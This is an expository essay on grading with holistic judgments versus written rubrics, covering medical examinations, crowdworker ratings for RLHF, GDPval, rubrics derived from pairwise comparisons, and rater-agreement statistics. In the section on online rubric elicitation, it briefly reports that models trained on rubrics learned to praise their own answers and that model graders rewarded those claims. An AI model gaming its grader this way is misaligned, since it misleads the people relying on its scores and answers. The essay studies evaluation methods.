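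Sadler knew Meehl's work but thought that research comparing formulas with experts offered little guidance for grading. Qualities such as originality are not measurements as test scores are, and teachers choose criteria and weights at their own discretion, without evidence that their choices are right. There is also no later outcome to check grades against, whether they come from criteria or from overall judgment. Sadler prefers overall judgment because, when properly made, it can in principle take more into account.

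Sadler acknowledges that actual markers fall short of that ideal. After a run of excellent essays, they give a mediocre one a lower grade than it would otherwise get. They get tired, drift toward leniency or severity, and let their knowledge of a student's personality or ethnicity influence the grade. He expects judgments on separate criteria to suffer from some of the same problems. He also says the weaknesses of preset criteria do not by themselves prove the case for holistic grading.

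### Checklists and examiners in medicine

Medical educators have tested the two methods on human examiners. Many medical schools use an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of stations. At each station, they might interview an actor playing a patient or perform a procedure while an examiner watches. The examiner can tick off actions on a checklist, such as asking about allergies, or use a global rating scale to judge the performance more broadly.

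In the late 1990s, Regehr and colleagues compared checklists with experts' global ratings in an examination that included surgical tasks. The global ratings were more consistent from station to station, and more valid when checked against the candidates' level of training and independent evaluations of the surgical results. Experts who also had a checklist gave global ratings that were no more reliable or valid than those of experts without one. This is evidence against the idea that a checklist helps raters notice more, although these raters were experts, who may have needed the least help.

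In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues had medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors interview actors who played psychiatric patients. The experienced doctors got the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores. A likely reason is that a checklist gives points for each question asked, while an experienced doctor asks fewer questions and goes straight to those that matter. The checklist rewarded thoroughness, which is reasonable to want from a student but is a poor measure of expertise.

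Later research was more favorable to checklists. A systematic review of work up to February 2013 found 45 studies in which examiners used both checklists and overall ratings to score simulated clinical tasks, most often surgery. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76, and the evidence linking each to other measures of performance was usually similar. The review also pooled reliability figures, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

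| | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Between items on the same form | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The bottom row shows that many global rating scales have several items, so they are not purely holistic. Examiners may be rating a few broad qualities separately. But scores on the items agree so closely that examiners may instead be recording one overall impression several times. This would be a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria.

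Checklists also did well in a study of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Global ratings rose with experience while checklist scores did not at only one of 27 stations. At 13 stations, both rose equally. A common weakness of this research is that the same examiner often fills in the checklist before giving the global rating. A study of 96 medical students avoided this by having examiners score 39 students with checklists and give the other 57 a single global rating at each station. The two methods were equally reliable and correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test.

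These studies suggest that expert examiners lose little by judging a performance as a whole, and that checklists are riskiest when the people being assessed are themselves experts. One global rating scale can also be used for many tasks, whereas each task needs its own checklist. The findings are less encouraging for holistic judgment by lay raters, because global ratings did best when experts made them.

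It is also unclear how far the results apply to AI outputs. Level of training gives researchers a rough independent standard of quality, and AI answers have nothing similar. Even in medicine the standard is imperfect, because senior doctors may seem more confident and examiners may reward that confidence. This is less of a concern for the evaluations of surgical results in Regehr's study.

### Letting raters decide what "helpful" means

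Early work on RLHF used holistic judgments from much less expert raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected a large set of human preferences from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers asked a model for help with tasks of their own choosing and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

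Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, because they wanted to test a training method rather than define those words. When the researchers compared AI responses themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Polanyi and Sadler wrote about skilled judges, so they offer little support for this practice. The better defense is that people know best what they find helpful. That defense is reasonable when someone asks for birthday party ideas, but not when someone asks about drug interactions.

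### Professionals judging professional work

The experts on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval are closer to the judges that Polanyi and Sadler had in mind. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied a finished piece of work for each. Other experts ranked unlabeled work for 220 of these tasks, using the request and any reference files, and explained their choices in writing. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task.

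The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the original results, published in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. It was particularly strong on layout and other visual aspects, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. An overall verdict takes both into account without anyone deciding in advance how much good layout should count against a wrong figure. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, especially its formatting, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

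The 71% agreement between experts is about 15 points higher than random choices would produce. The formula counts half an agreement when one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie, so two experts choosing at random among the model, the professional and a tie would score about 56%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. It will probably fall as models improve, even if the experts judge as carefully as before.

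GDPval also uses some written criteria. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the task writers also wrote detailed scoring rubrics to make grading more consistent and transparent. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that the experts used such rubrics when they compared the work. They still gave an overall verdict, but because they had rubrics, GDPval can't show how well experts judge without them. The benchmark also excludes tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, although experts may draw on such knowledge when they grade.

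Models soon caught up with the professionals. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 80.3%. When models nearly always match the human work, comparisons with that work are a poor way to tell which model is better. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested comparing new models with strong older ones instead.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, added a benchmark called AA-Briefcase to its main index. AA-Briefcase covers long office projects and combines rubric scoring with pairwise comparison. In October, the company removed its own version of GDPval from the index and kept AA-Briefcase. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who run a rival benchmark, object that GDPval chooses occupations by their share of the economy and not from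 the areas where Kan and colleagues expect AI to matter most. Their objection does not concern how experts grade.

A high win rate also doesn't mean the work is good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks differ from GDPval's, so the results don't contradict each other. But Hong asked whether the work was good enough, which raters can't determine by comparing it with somebody else's work.

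### Auditing a verdict without reasons

Critics of holistic judgment object that nobody can audit an unexplained verdict, because it offers nothing specific to dispute. Yang and colleagues found that the lawyers in their study did better with comparisons than with rubrics, but they acknowledge that preferences are hard to separate once they are combined into a ranking.

Defenders can reply that raters may give their reasons after the verdict. GDPval shows how useful this can be, since the win rate alone would not have revealed why models lost or how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' written explanations and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. They also asked other experts to rate the work with which GPT-5 had lost. Most commonly, these experts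 rated it acceptable but weaker. In about 29% of ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, and in another 23% they judged it better than the professional's.

Defenders of overall judgment can also question how much a completed rubric reveals. If markers decide on a grade and then adjust the criterion scores to fit, as Sadler describes, the scores do not show how they reached it. Sadler writes that explicit schemes create a "veil of rigour" that makes the result harder for students to question.

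But reasons written after an overall verdict may be just as unreliable. If Polanyi is right, they will also leave out the part of the expert's knowledge that holistic judgment is supposed to capture. An auditor can still test the verdicts themselves, for example by giving the same pair to another expert, reversing the order of the answers, or inserting a known error to see whether the preference changes. A developer can use these tests to decide whether to trust a group of raters. They are less useful for explaining a particular verdict to those who lose out from it, like the departments that stood to lose fellowships at Oregon.

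## The case for deriving criteria from judgments

An expert can catch the most important fault in an answer when a written list of criteria misses it, but may leave no record of the reason. Some researchers therefore propose judging first and writing the criteria afterward. Raters give verdicts on some outputs, and someone writes down the criteria those verdicts reveal, then revises the list in light of later verdicts. In the ibuprofen example, the rubric writer would ask why the doctor preferred answer A, then add a criterion about spacing the doses. Model graders could apply the longer list to thousands of answers that the doctor never reads.

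### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a small study of software practitioners, provides evidence that people work out their criteria while judging. Its nine participants, who use language models in their jobs, evaluated how well a model extracted names, such as those of companies, from 100 tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen writes several automatic checks, as program code or as instructions to a model grader, and keeps the one that best matches the user's marks.

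Of the nine participants, six began by asking the tool for criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded between five and ten outputs before choosing any criteria. Grading changed people's criteria even when they had graded some outputs first. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them discover what their criteria are. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names.

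Sadler had described the same thing in teachers who discover a criterion while reading an essay. But the study doesn't show that the revised criteria were better. The two participants who relaxed their rule may have realized that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Participants also didn't always trust the resulting checks. When Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the final checks matched their grades, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8.

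Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied what criteria people can write before they see any output. They presented the study in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users of such services each wrote criteria for three requests in either nutrition or mathematics teaching. Five AI models wrote criteria for the requests in both fields. The people and models then read three AI answers to each request and revised their criteria.

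The experts wrote many of their most specific criteria before seeing an answer. One dietitian required any recommended cereal to contain less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fiber. Lay users cared more about layout and plain language, and the models' criteria largely restated the request. After reading the answers, all three groups wrote criteria about features of those answers. Experts also responded to errors and lay users to gaps, but the models did neither.

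Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged workflow that uses each group where it is strongest. Their results suggest asking experts for some criteria at the start, because a dietitian who already knows the sugar limit might think less about it after reading three answers that ignore it. They also warn that models writing criteria from outputs on their own may build the outputs' errors into the criteria. The proposal is based on interviews with 20 people, and its effect on rating accuracy has not yet been tested.

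### From comparisons to criteria

Extraction usually starts with two answers to the same prompt, since a difference between them gives the rubric's author something to describe. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. A rater picks the better answer.
2. A person or an AI model lists the differences that the existing rubric does not cover.
3. The same person or model turns the important differences into weighted criteria and removes duplicates.
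4. A grader scores both answers with the new rubric to see whether the preferred one wins. The test is more convincing on pairs that played no part in writing the rubric.
5. If the preferred answer loses, someone revises the rubric.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria while a model is training. They argue that no rubric written in advance can cover everything a model will learn to do. For example, models trained on rubrics have started to praise their own answers, calling their advice "the most relevant", and model graders have scored the answers as if these claims were true.

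The researchers start with human-written rubrics, which average about 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for scientific ones. At each training step, the current model and an earlier version of it each write eight answers to a prompt. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and writes criteria for differences the rubric missed. This adds about eight criteria once duplicates are removed, and a model grader then uses the longer rubric to score the new answers.

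The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns give the percentage of comparisons it won, with models as judges, and the last column gives its accuracy on science questions.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
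| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria derived from pairs of answers helped more than criteria derived from single answers. On AlpacaEval, they raised the win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 points after adjustment for length, so much of the gain seems to have come with longer answers.

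Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add criteria. Suppose that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. Training adjusts the model in a direction that depends on the scores. If g is the direction that true quality would give and g′ the direction that the rubric gives, then

‖g − g′‖ ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where G measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to small changes in the model. Each missing criterion that someone adds lowers this limit on the error. The result assumes that the added criteria belong to true quality and have the right weights. It also assumes that quality is a weighted sum, which Sadler denies.

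No human chooses between the answers in this method, and the instructions to o3-mini do not say which one is better, so the model has to judge which differences are improvements. An example in the paper shows how this can go wrong. Two answers explain how to test for carbon dioxide with limewater, which the gas turns milky. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and Rezaei and colleagues treat this as a desirable feature that the rubric fails to reward. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward a false claim. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists criteria that favor worse answers among the common faults of generated rubrics, along with poor coverage and overlapping criteria.

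### Learning rubrics from experts' choices

Human verdicts can supply the missing direction. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected them for AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of reports on the same question and picked the better one overall. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and a majority vote decided which report was better.

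The researchers trained an AI model to write a rubric for each question, so the experts did not have to write any criteria. The model proposes several weighted rubrics, and a grader model uses each one to score both reports, giving 1 to 10 points per criterion. A rubric receives a reward of +1 if the report that the experts preferred gets the higher weighted average, and −1 otherwise. The researchers also reward rubrics that another model rates as coherent and complete, and penalize those in the wrong format. Over time, the model learns to write rubrics that receive higher rewards.

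They tested the result on pairs that they had kept out of training.

| How the researchers ranked the two reports | Agreement with the experts' majority |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by humans | 48.78% |
| GPT-5's choice, without a rubric | 59.93% |
| Rubrics by GPT-5 | 60.80% |
| Rubrics by Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training | 58.54% |
| The same model, trained only on another model's opinion of its rubrics | 61.50% |
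| The same model, trained on experts' verdicts | 64.81% |
| The same model, trained on both | 65.68% |

The general rubric did no better than chance, and the experts' verdicts account for most of the improvement from training. Still, the best rubrics ranked about a third of the pairs differently from the experts, who agreed with one another only 71.4% of the time. With roughly 565 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the best rubrics' lead over GPT-5's is less certain than their lead over the general rubric.

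The learned rubrics also worked better than GPT-5's as training rewards. One report-writing system scored 41.8 on a public benchmark before this training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's rubrics, and 49.3 after training with the learned ones. Model graders gave these scores, so the experts might not have seen the same improvement.

### Expert writing as the standard

Researchers at Meta assumed that experts write better than models, instead of using verdicts on individual pairs. In September 2026 one of them, Jason Weston, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Slop is a common term for fluent but poor AI writing.

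Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that researchers removed sections from published computer-science papers and had models write replacements of similar length. Model graders preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for the task, the replacement scored higher every time. Such rubrics tended to reward breadth and penalize authors for leaving things out on purpose, much as medical checklists gave experienced doctors low scores for asking fewer questions.

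*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes Meta's remedy. The researchers pair an expert's passage with a model's continuation of the same text, and learn to generate rubrics that score the expert as far above the model as possible. They train the model on those rubrics, look for new rubrics that separate the improved model from the experts, and repeat until they can no longer find a gap. The procedure resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to detect them.

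In a first check, Meta used 52 sections from 13 papers and kept five of the papers for testing. In those five, the experts' sections initially scored 4.2 points below the model's. After seven rounds of revising the instructions for writing rubrics, the experts' sections scored 2.76 points above the model's. This shows that revising the instructions can make a model grader favor expert writing, though the sample is small.

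Meta then trained the model Qwen3.5-27B on a larger collection. On a scale where the experts' own writing counts as 10, the trained model's paper sections scored 9.60 on the least favorable of three learned rubrics. Humans made only 38 judgments of the results. The researchers rated sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18, and readers of short stories preferred it 19 times out of 20. Training evidently improved the writing, but none of these judgments compared it with an expert's. The evidence that it came close to expert level is model graders' scores on Meta's own rubrics, which the researchers say may still favor their model. The method also worked poorly for Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

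### Causes and correlates

A criterion derived from raters' verdicts may describe what the raters cared about, or only something that tended to occur alongside it. The doctor's choice of answer A over B fits at least three criteria: that a good answer is short, that it does not mention the kidneys, and that it makes no false claim about spacing the doses. Each ranks this pair correctly, but the second would penalize useful advice about the kidneys.

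More pairs help only if false claims and length don't always go together in them. If false claims occur mostly in long answers, a rubric that rewards brevity will keep matching the doctor's judgments. Its weakness will appear when a model trained on it starts writing short answers that contain false claims.

Lv and colleagues' method is open to this problem because its main reward depends only on which report scores higher. If experts usually prefer the longer report, a rubric that favors length will earn +1 most of the time. The researchers tested how well the rubrics ranked reports and how well they worked for training models, but did not audit every criterion. Gunjal and colleagues warn more generally that preference rankings often contain human artifacts, and criteria derived from those rankings can inherit them.

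Meta's method is even more vulnerable because any consistent difference between expert and AI text can widen the gap in scores, including quirks of style that no reader minds. Keeping the sections to a similar length removed one such difference. But training stops when the rubrics no longer separate expert text from AI text, so the goal is writing that resembles an expert's, which may still contain false claims.

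The rubric's author can test a suspected cause by changing one feature at a time. Suppose the author deletes the false sentence from answer B and shows the doctor both answers again. If the doctor now prefers B, its length was not the main problem. The lawyers' study tested the effect of length in a similar way.

Besides judging a text overall, raters can mark the passages they find faulty, as expert writers did with 150 news articles and other texts for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025). This ties each complaint to particular words. Asking raters for their reasons is simpler, but people sometimes invent reasons after they have judged.

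One advantage of an extracted rubric over a reward model trained on the same verdicts is that a person can read it and remove a bad criterion. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that tests draft rubrics on example answers, fills gaps and removes misleading criteria without new human ratings. The paper still recommends that human experts always review the result.

### What never reaches the list

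Comparing two answers cannot reveal a fault that both share. If both ibuprofen answers claimed that spacing the doses solves the problem, the doctor would have to choose between them on other grounds. Rezaei and colleagues make this limit explicit by telling o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the answers and not on its own knowledge. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. This made the comparisons harder and more informative about fine differences, but left few chances to learn that experts reject a report for factual errors.

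Some criteria are left off the list because nobody states them fully. Participants in the EvalGen study all wanted to keep hashtags out of the extracted names. One meant that the tool should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check for the symbol, which suited only the second participant. More grading would not have helped the first, because every check the tool had generated was based on the same misreading of the criterion. That participant could have explained the rule, but Polanyi argued that experts cannot always explain theirs.

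*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies a test that detects some judgments a weighted list of criteria cannot reproduce. Its 80 human raters had compared answers both on separate criteria and overall. Suppose a rater finds one answer more accurate and another clearer by the same margin, and prefers the more accurate one. A weighted sum can match that choice only if accuracy counts for more than clarity. If the same rater later makes the opposite choice between two answers with the same differences, no set of weights can fit both verdicts.

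The cause of such a conflict is not clear from the verdicts alone. The rater may have been careless, a missing criterion may have decided one of the cases, or the importance of clarity may depend on the answer, as Sadler would expect. Even when a set of weights fits all the verdicts, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* recommends checking the weights against further verdicts.

If a developer trains a model only on the extracted rubric, whatever the rubric leaves out has no effect on the training score. Revising the rubric adds the missing criteria that someone eventually manages to put into words. To capture the rest, the developer has to keep some overall verdicts in the training signal, as DeepMind did when it trained Sparrow on both rule violations and raters' preferences. But this also brings back the influence of any irrelevant features that swayed the raters, such as length.

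## Do raters agree more when they have a rubric?

Human raters usually agree more when they work from the same written criteria. DeepMind's raters agreed more when they had specific rules, and so did the experts who compared web pages for Li and colleagues, although most of the experts' gain came from ties. Research on student work and medical answers provides a good deal more evidence, but its reliability figures do not all measure the same thing.

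### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa takes the share of cases in which two raters agree and corrects it for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each of them uses each answer. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers.

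The experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues provide an example. Two experts who read the same pair of reports preferred the same one 71.4% of the time. They could not declare a tie, and the researchers randomized which report appeared first, so guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Therefore

κ = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428

The experts' kappa was about 0.43, which means their agreement was about 43% of the way from chance to perfect. Statisticians often call values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", although the cutoffs are only a convention. Across subjects, kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

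This kappa depends on how the researchers set up the task. They accepted only experts who matched the researchers' own verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, which probably raised agreement. They also removed the weaker reports, which probably lowered agreement by leaving pairs of similar quality. The experts gave one overall verdict, but their instructions listed four qualities to consider and specified which should take priority in a conflict. Comparing this kappa with one from another study would therefore provide only weak evidence about whether rubrics help.

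### Evidence from education

In 2007 the education researchers Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if raters score each criterion separately, the criteria are specific to the task, and raters also get examples or training. They did not find that rubrics by themselves make judgments more valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* reports that rubrics can lead raters to interpret students' work in relatively similar ways, but calls for more rigorous research. Some of the benefit may come from the examples and training, which raters who give overall verdicts could also receive.

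Other education researchers study comparative judgment, which scores students' work from pairwise comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analyzed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, up from the usual 0.7. An earlier meta-analysis of 49 assessments found that reaching a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 takes 26 to 37.

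A reliability of 0.8 can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa measures agreement between individual raters, while the meta-analyses report the reliability of a ranking that pools many people's choices. One of their measures, scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the spread in the final scores reflects real differences between the pieces of work. Another, split-halves reliability, measures how closely two rankings match when each is built from the choices of half the assessors.

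Pooling makes a large difference. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n such raters correlate at

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3 and ten raters in each group, the reliability of the average is 0.81, so ten raters who agree poorly as individuals can produce a reliable average. This is also true of rubric scores, so a fair test would give both methods the same amount of rating time and compare the pooled results. Later research found that some early supporters of comparative judgment were too optimistic in claiming it was more reliable than rubrics, given the number of comparisons that studies usually collected.

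### Physicians and single criteria

HealthBench, the set of health conversations that Gunjal and colleagues used, shows how often experts agree on individual criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A model grader, GPT-4.1, scores answers on these criteria.

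OpenAI had physicians mark some of the same criteria to check the grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, covering 34 widely used criteria. Usually two physicians judged whether a particular answer met a particular criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance, so it isn't necessarily better than the agreement among Lv and colleagues' experts. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random that often would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. Kappa is only about 0.36 if every case is treated as having two raters, which 94% did. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians about as well as they matched each other.

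Wording the criteria better would probably not remove most of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria explained about 16% of the variation in whether physicians marked a criterion as met, but only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgment. Differences in physicians' strictness explained little.

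Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians may agree that the medical evidence is uncertain and that a good answer should say so. They have more trouble agreeing when they have to guess at the user's situation. In the ibuprofen example, one physician might assume that the user is young and healthy while another worries about kidney disease. Adding the user's age and medical history might then improve agreement more than rewriting the criterion.

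Even so, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians who would not give the same answer twice. HealthBench's data can't confirm this because no physician marked the same case again. But Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline condition.

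These physicians did not give overall verdicts, so HealthBench can't show whether the criteria made them agree more. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) includes a small comparison in which two different actors played the patient in each of ten medical scenarios. The researchers checked whether physicians and two AI systems ranked in the same order with both actors. Total scores on a rubric written for each case gave nearly the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.915, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship), while several broader ratings were less stable. This comparison is limited because the conversations also differed between actors and the rubric total combined many items.

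### Disagreeing on the parts but not the total

Adding up scores on separate criteria can hide a lot of disagreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) studied 631 German students' answers to questions in economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters scored each answer on several criteria, such as whether it was coherent or named a particular treatment. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table omits a preliminary check of whether the student took the task seriously.

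| Task | Lowest criterion | Average of the criteria | Highest criterion | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging people to save energy | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pilots' strike | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Moving a startup | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Wind park | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Breathing problems on Everest | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Failing eyesight | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
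| Spider bite | −0.02 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Toddler's ear infection | 0.03 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

In every task, raters agreed more on the total score than they did, on average, on the individual criteria. Baumartz and colleagues call the total "holistic" and suggest that raters who disagree about details can still agree on a holistic assessment.

However, the total is the average of a rater's scores on the separate criteria, not an overall verdict from the rater, so disagreements can cancel out. Suppose two raters mark ten yes-or-no criteria. One says an answer meets criteria 1 to 6, and the other says it meets criteria 3 to 8. Both give it 6 out of 10, although they disagree about four of the criteria. Averaging would produce some of the higher agreement even if the raters had no shared impression of the answer as a whole. They may have had one, but finding out would require asking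 them for it separately.

The total may still be good enough for ranking students, but it is much less useful for telling a student or an AI developer what was wrong with a particular answer.

Alpha can understate agreement when almost every answer gets the same mark. In the same data, raters on the pilots' strike task were unanimous 93% of the time about whether a student had taken it seriously, yet alpha was only 0.15. Nearly every student had, so the few disputed cases determined alpha.

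### Changing the rubric for a model grader

Criteria that help human raters agree may not help a model grader agree with them. Huynh and colleagues tested several versions of rubrics with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They took the human ratings from existing datasets and edited the rubrics only for the models, so their experiment can't show how the edits would affect human raters.

One of the datasets, InFoBench, contains AI answers that three experts rated in two ways. They gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instructions. The table shows how closely the models' rankings matched the experts', measured by Kendall's tau, separately for the overall scores and the yes-or-no answers.

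| What the model grader did | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Gave an overall score after seeing three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Answered all the yes-or-no questions at once | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Answered each question in a separate request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Answered each separately, with examples and context | 0.471 | 0.426 |

The models answered "yes" too often when given all the questions at once. Asking each question in a separate request largely fixed this, but the models still matched the experts less well on the yes-or-no questions than on the overall score. Huynh and colleagues ran similar tests on student essays, where examples and context helped GPT-4o more. Its agreement with human ratings of word choice, for example, rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Splitting an overall score into criteria helped on one essay topic but not consistently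 on the other two.

InFoBench also shows that the same people can judge the same answers differently depending on the rating method. Experts rated how well answers followed instructions, both with an overall score and with yes-or-no judgments on each instruction. The rankings from the two methods agreed with a tau of only 0.534, possibly because the yes-or-no ranking weighted every instruction equally and the experts' overall scores did not.

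Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, also found that more structure does not necessarily help models grade. They tested five models on four sets of expert-graded work. The models came closest to the experts' grades with a single rubric. Breaking the task into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. Gunjal and colleagues had similarly found that, in training, a grader that read the whole rubric and gave one score did best.

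In *NPCBench* (2026), which tests AI advice on a cancer of the nose and throat, the grader GPT-OSS-120B agreed with physicians on 81.4% of 548 judgments of single criteria. On another set of 1,013 judgments, agreement was 70.5%. The grader agreed with the physicians on 85.8% of the criteria they marked as absent but only 51.8% of those they marked as present. Some criteria describe errors in the advice, so a grader that often misses criteria that are present could let harmful mistakes pass.

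### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Raters may disagree because someone made a mistake or because they want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first kind of disagreement noise and the second signal. Clearer instructions can reduce noise, but disagreement that reflects raters' beliefs and experiences is information.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagreed in two large sets of human ratings of AI answers. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately for overall helpfulness, and the researchers inferred each rater's preferences from the scores. After the researchers set aside cases in which the raters had at most slight preferences, raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24%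 of HelpSteer2's. Weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs. Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively, and unclear requests to 20% and 22%. Factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. In one pair, a user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Either length could suit some readers.

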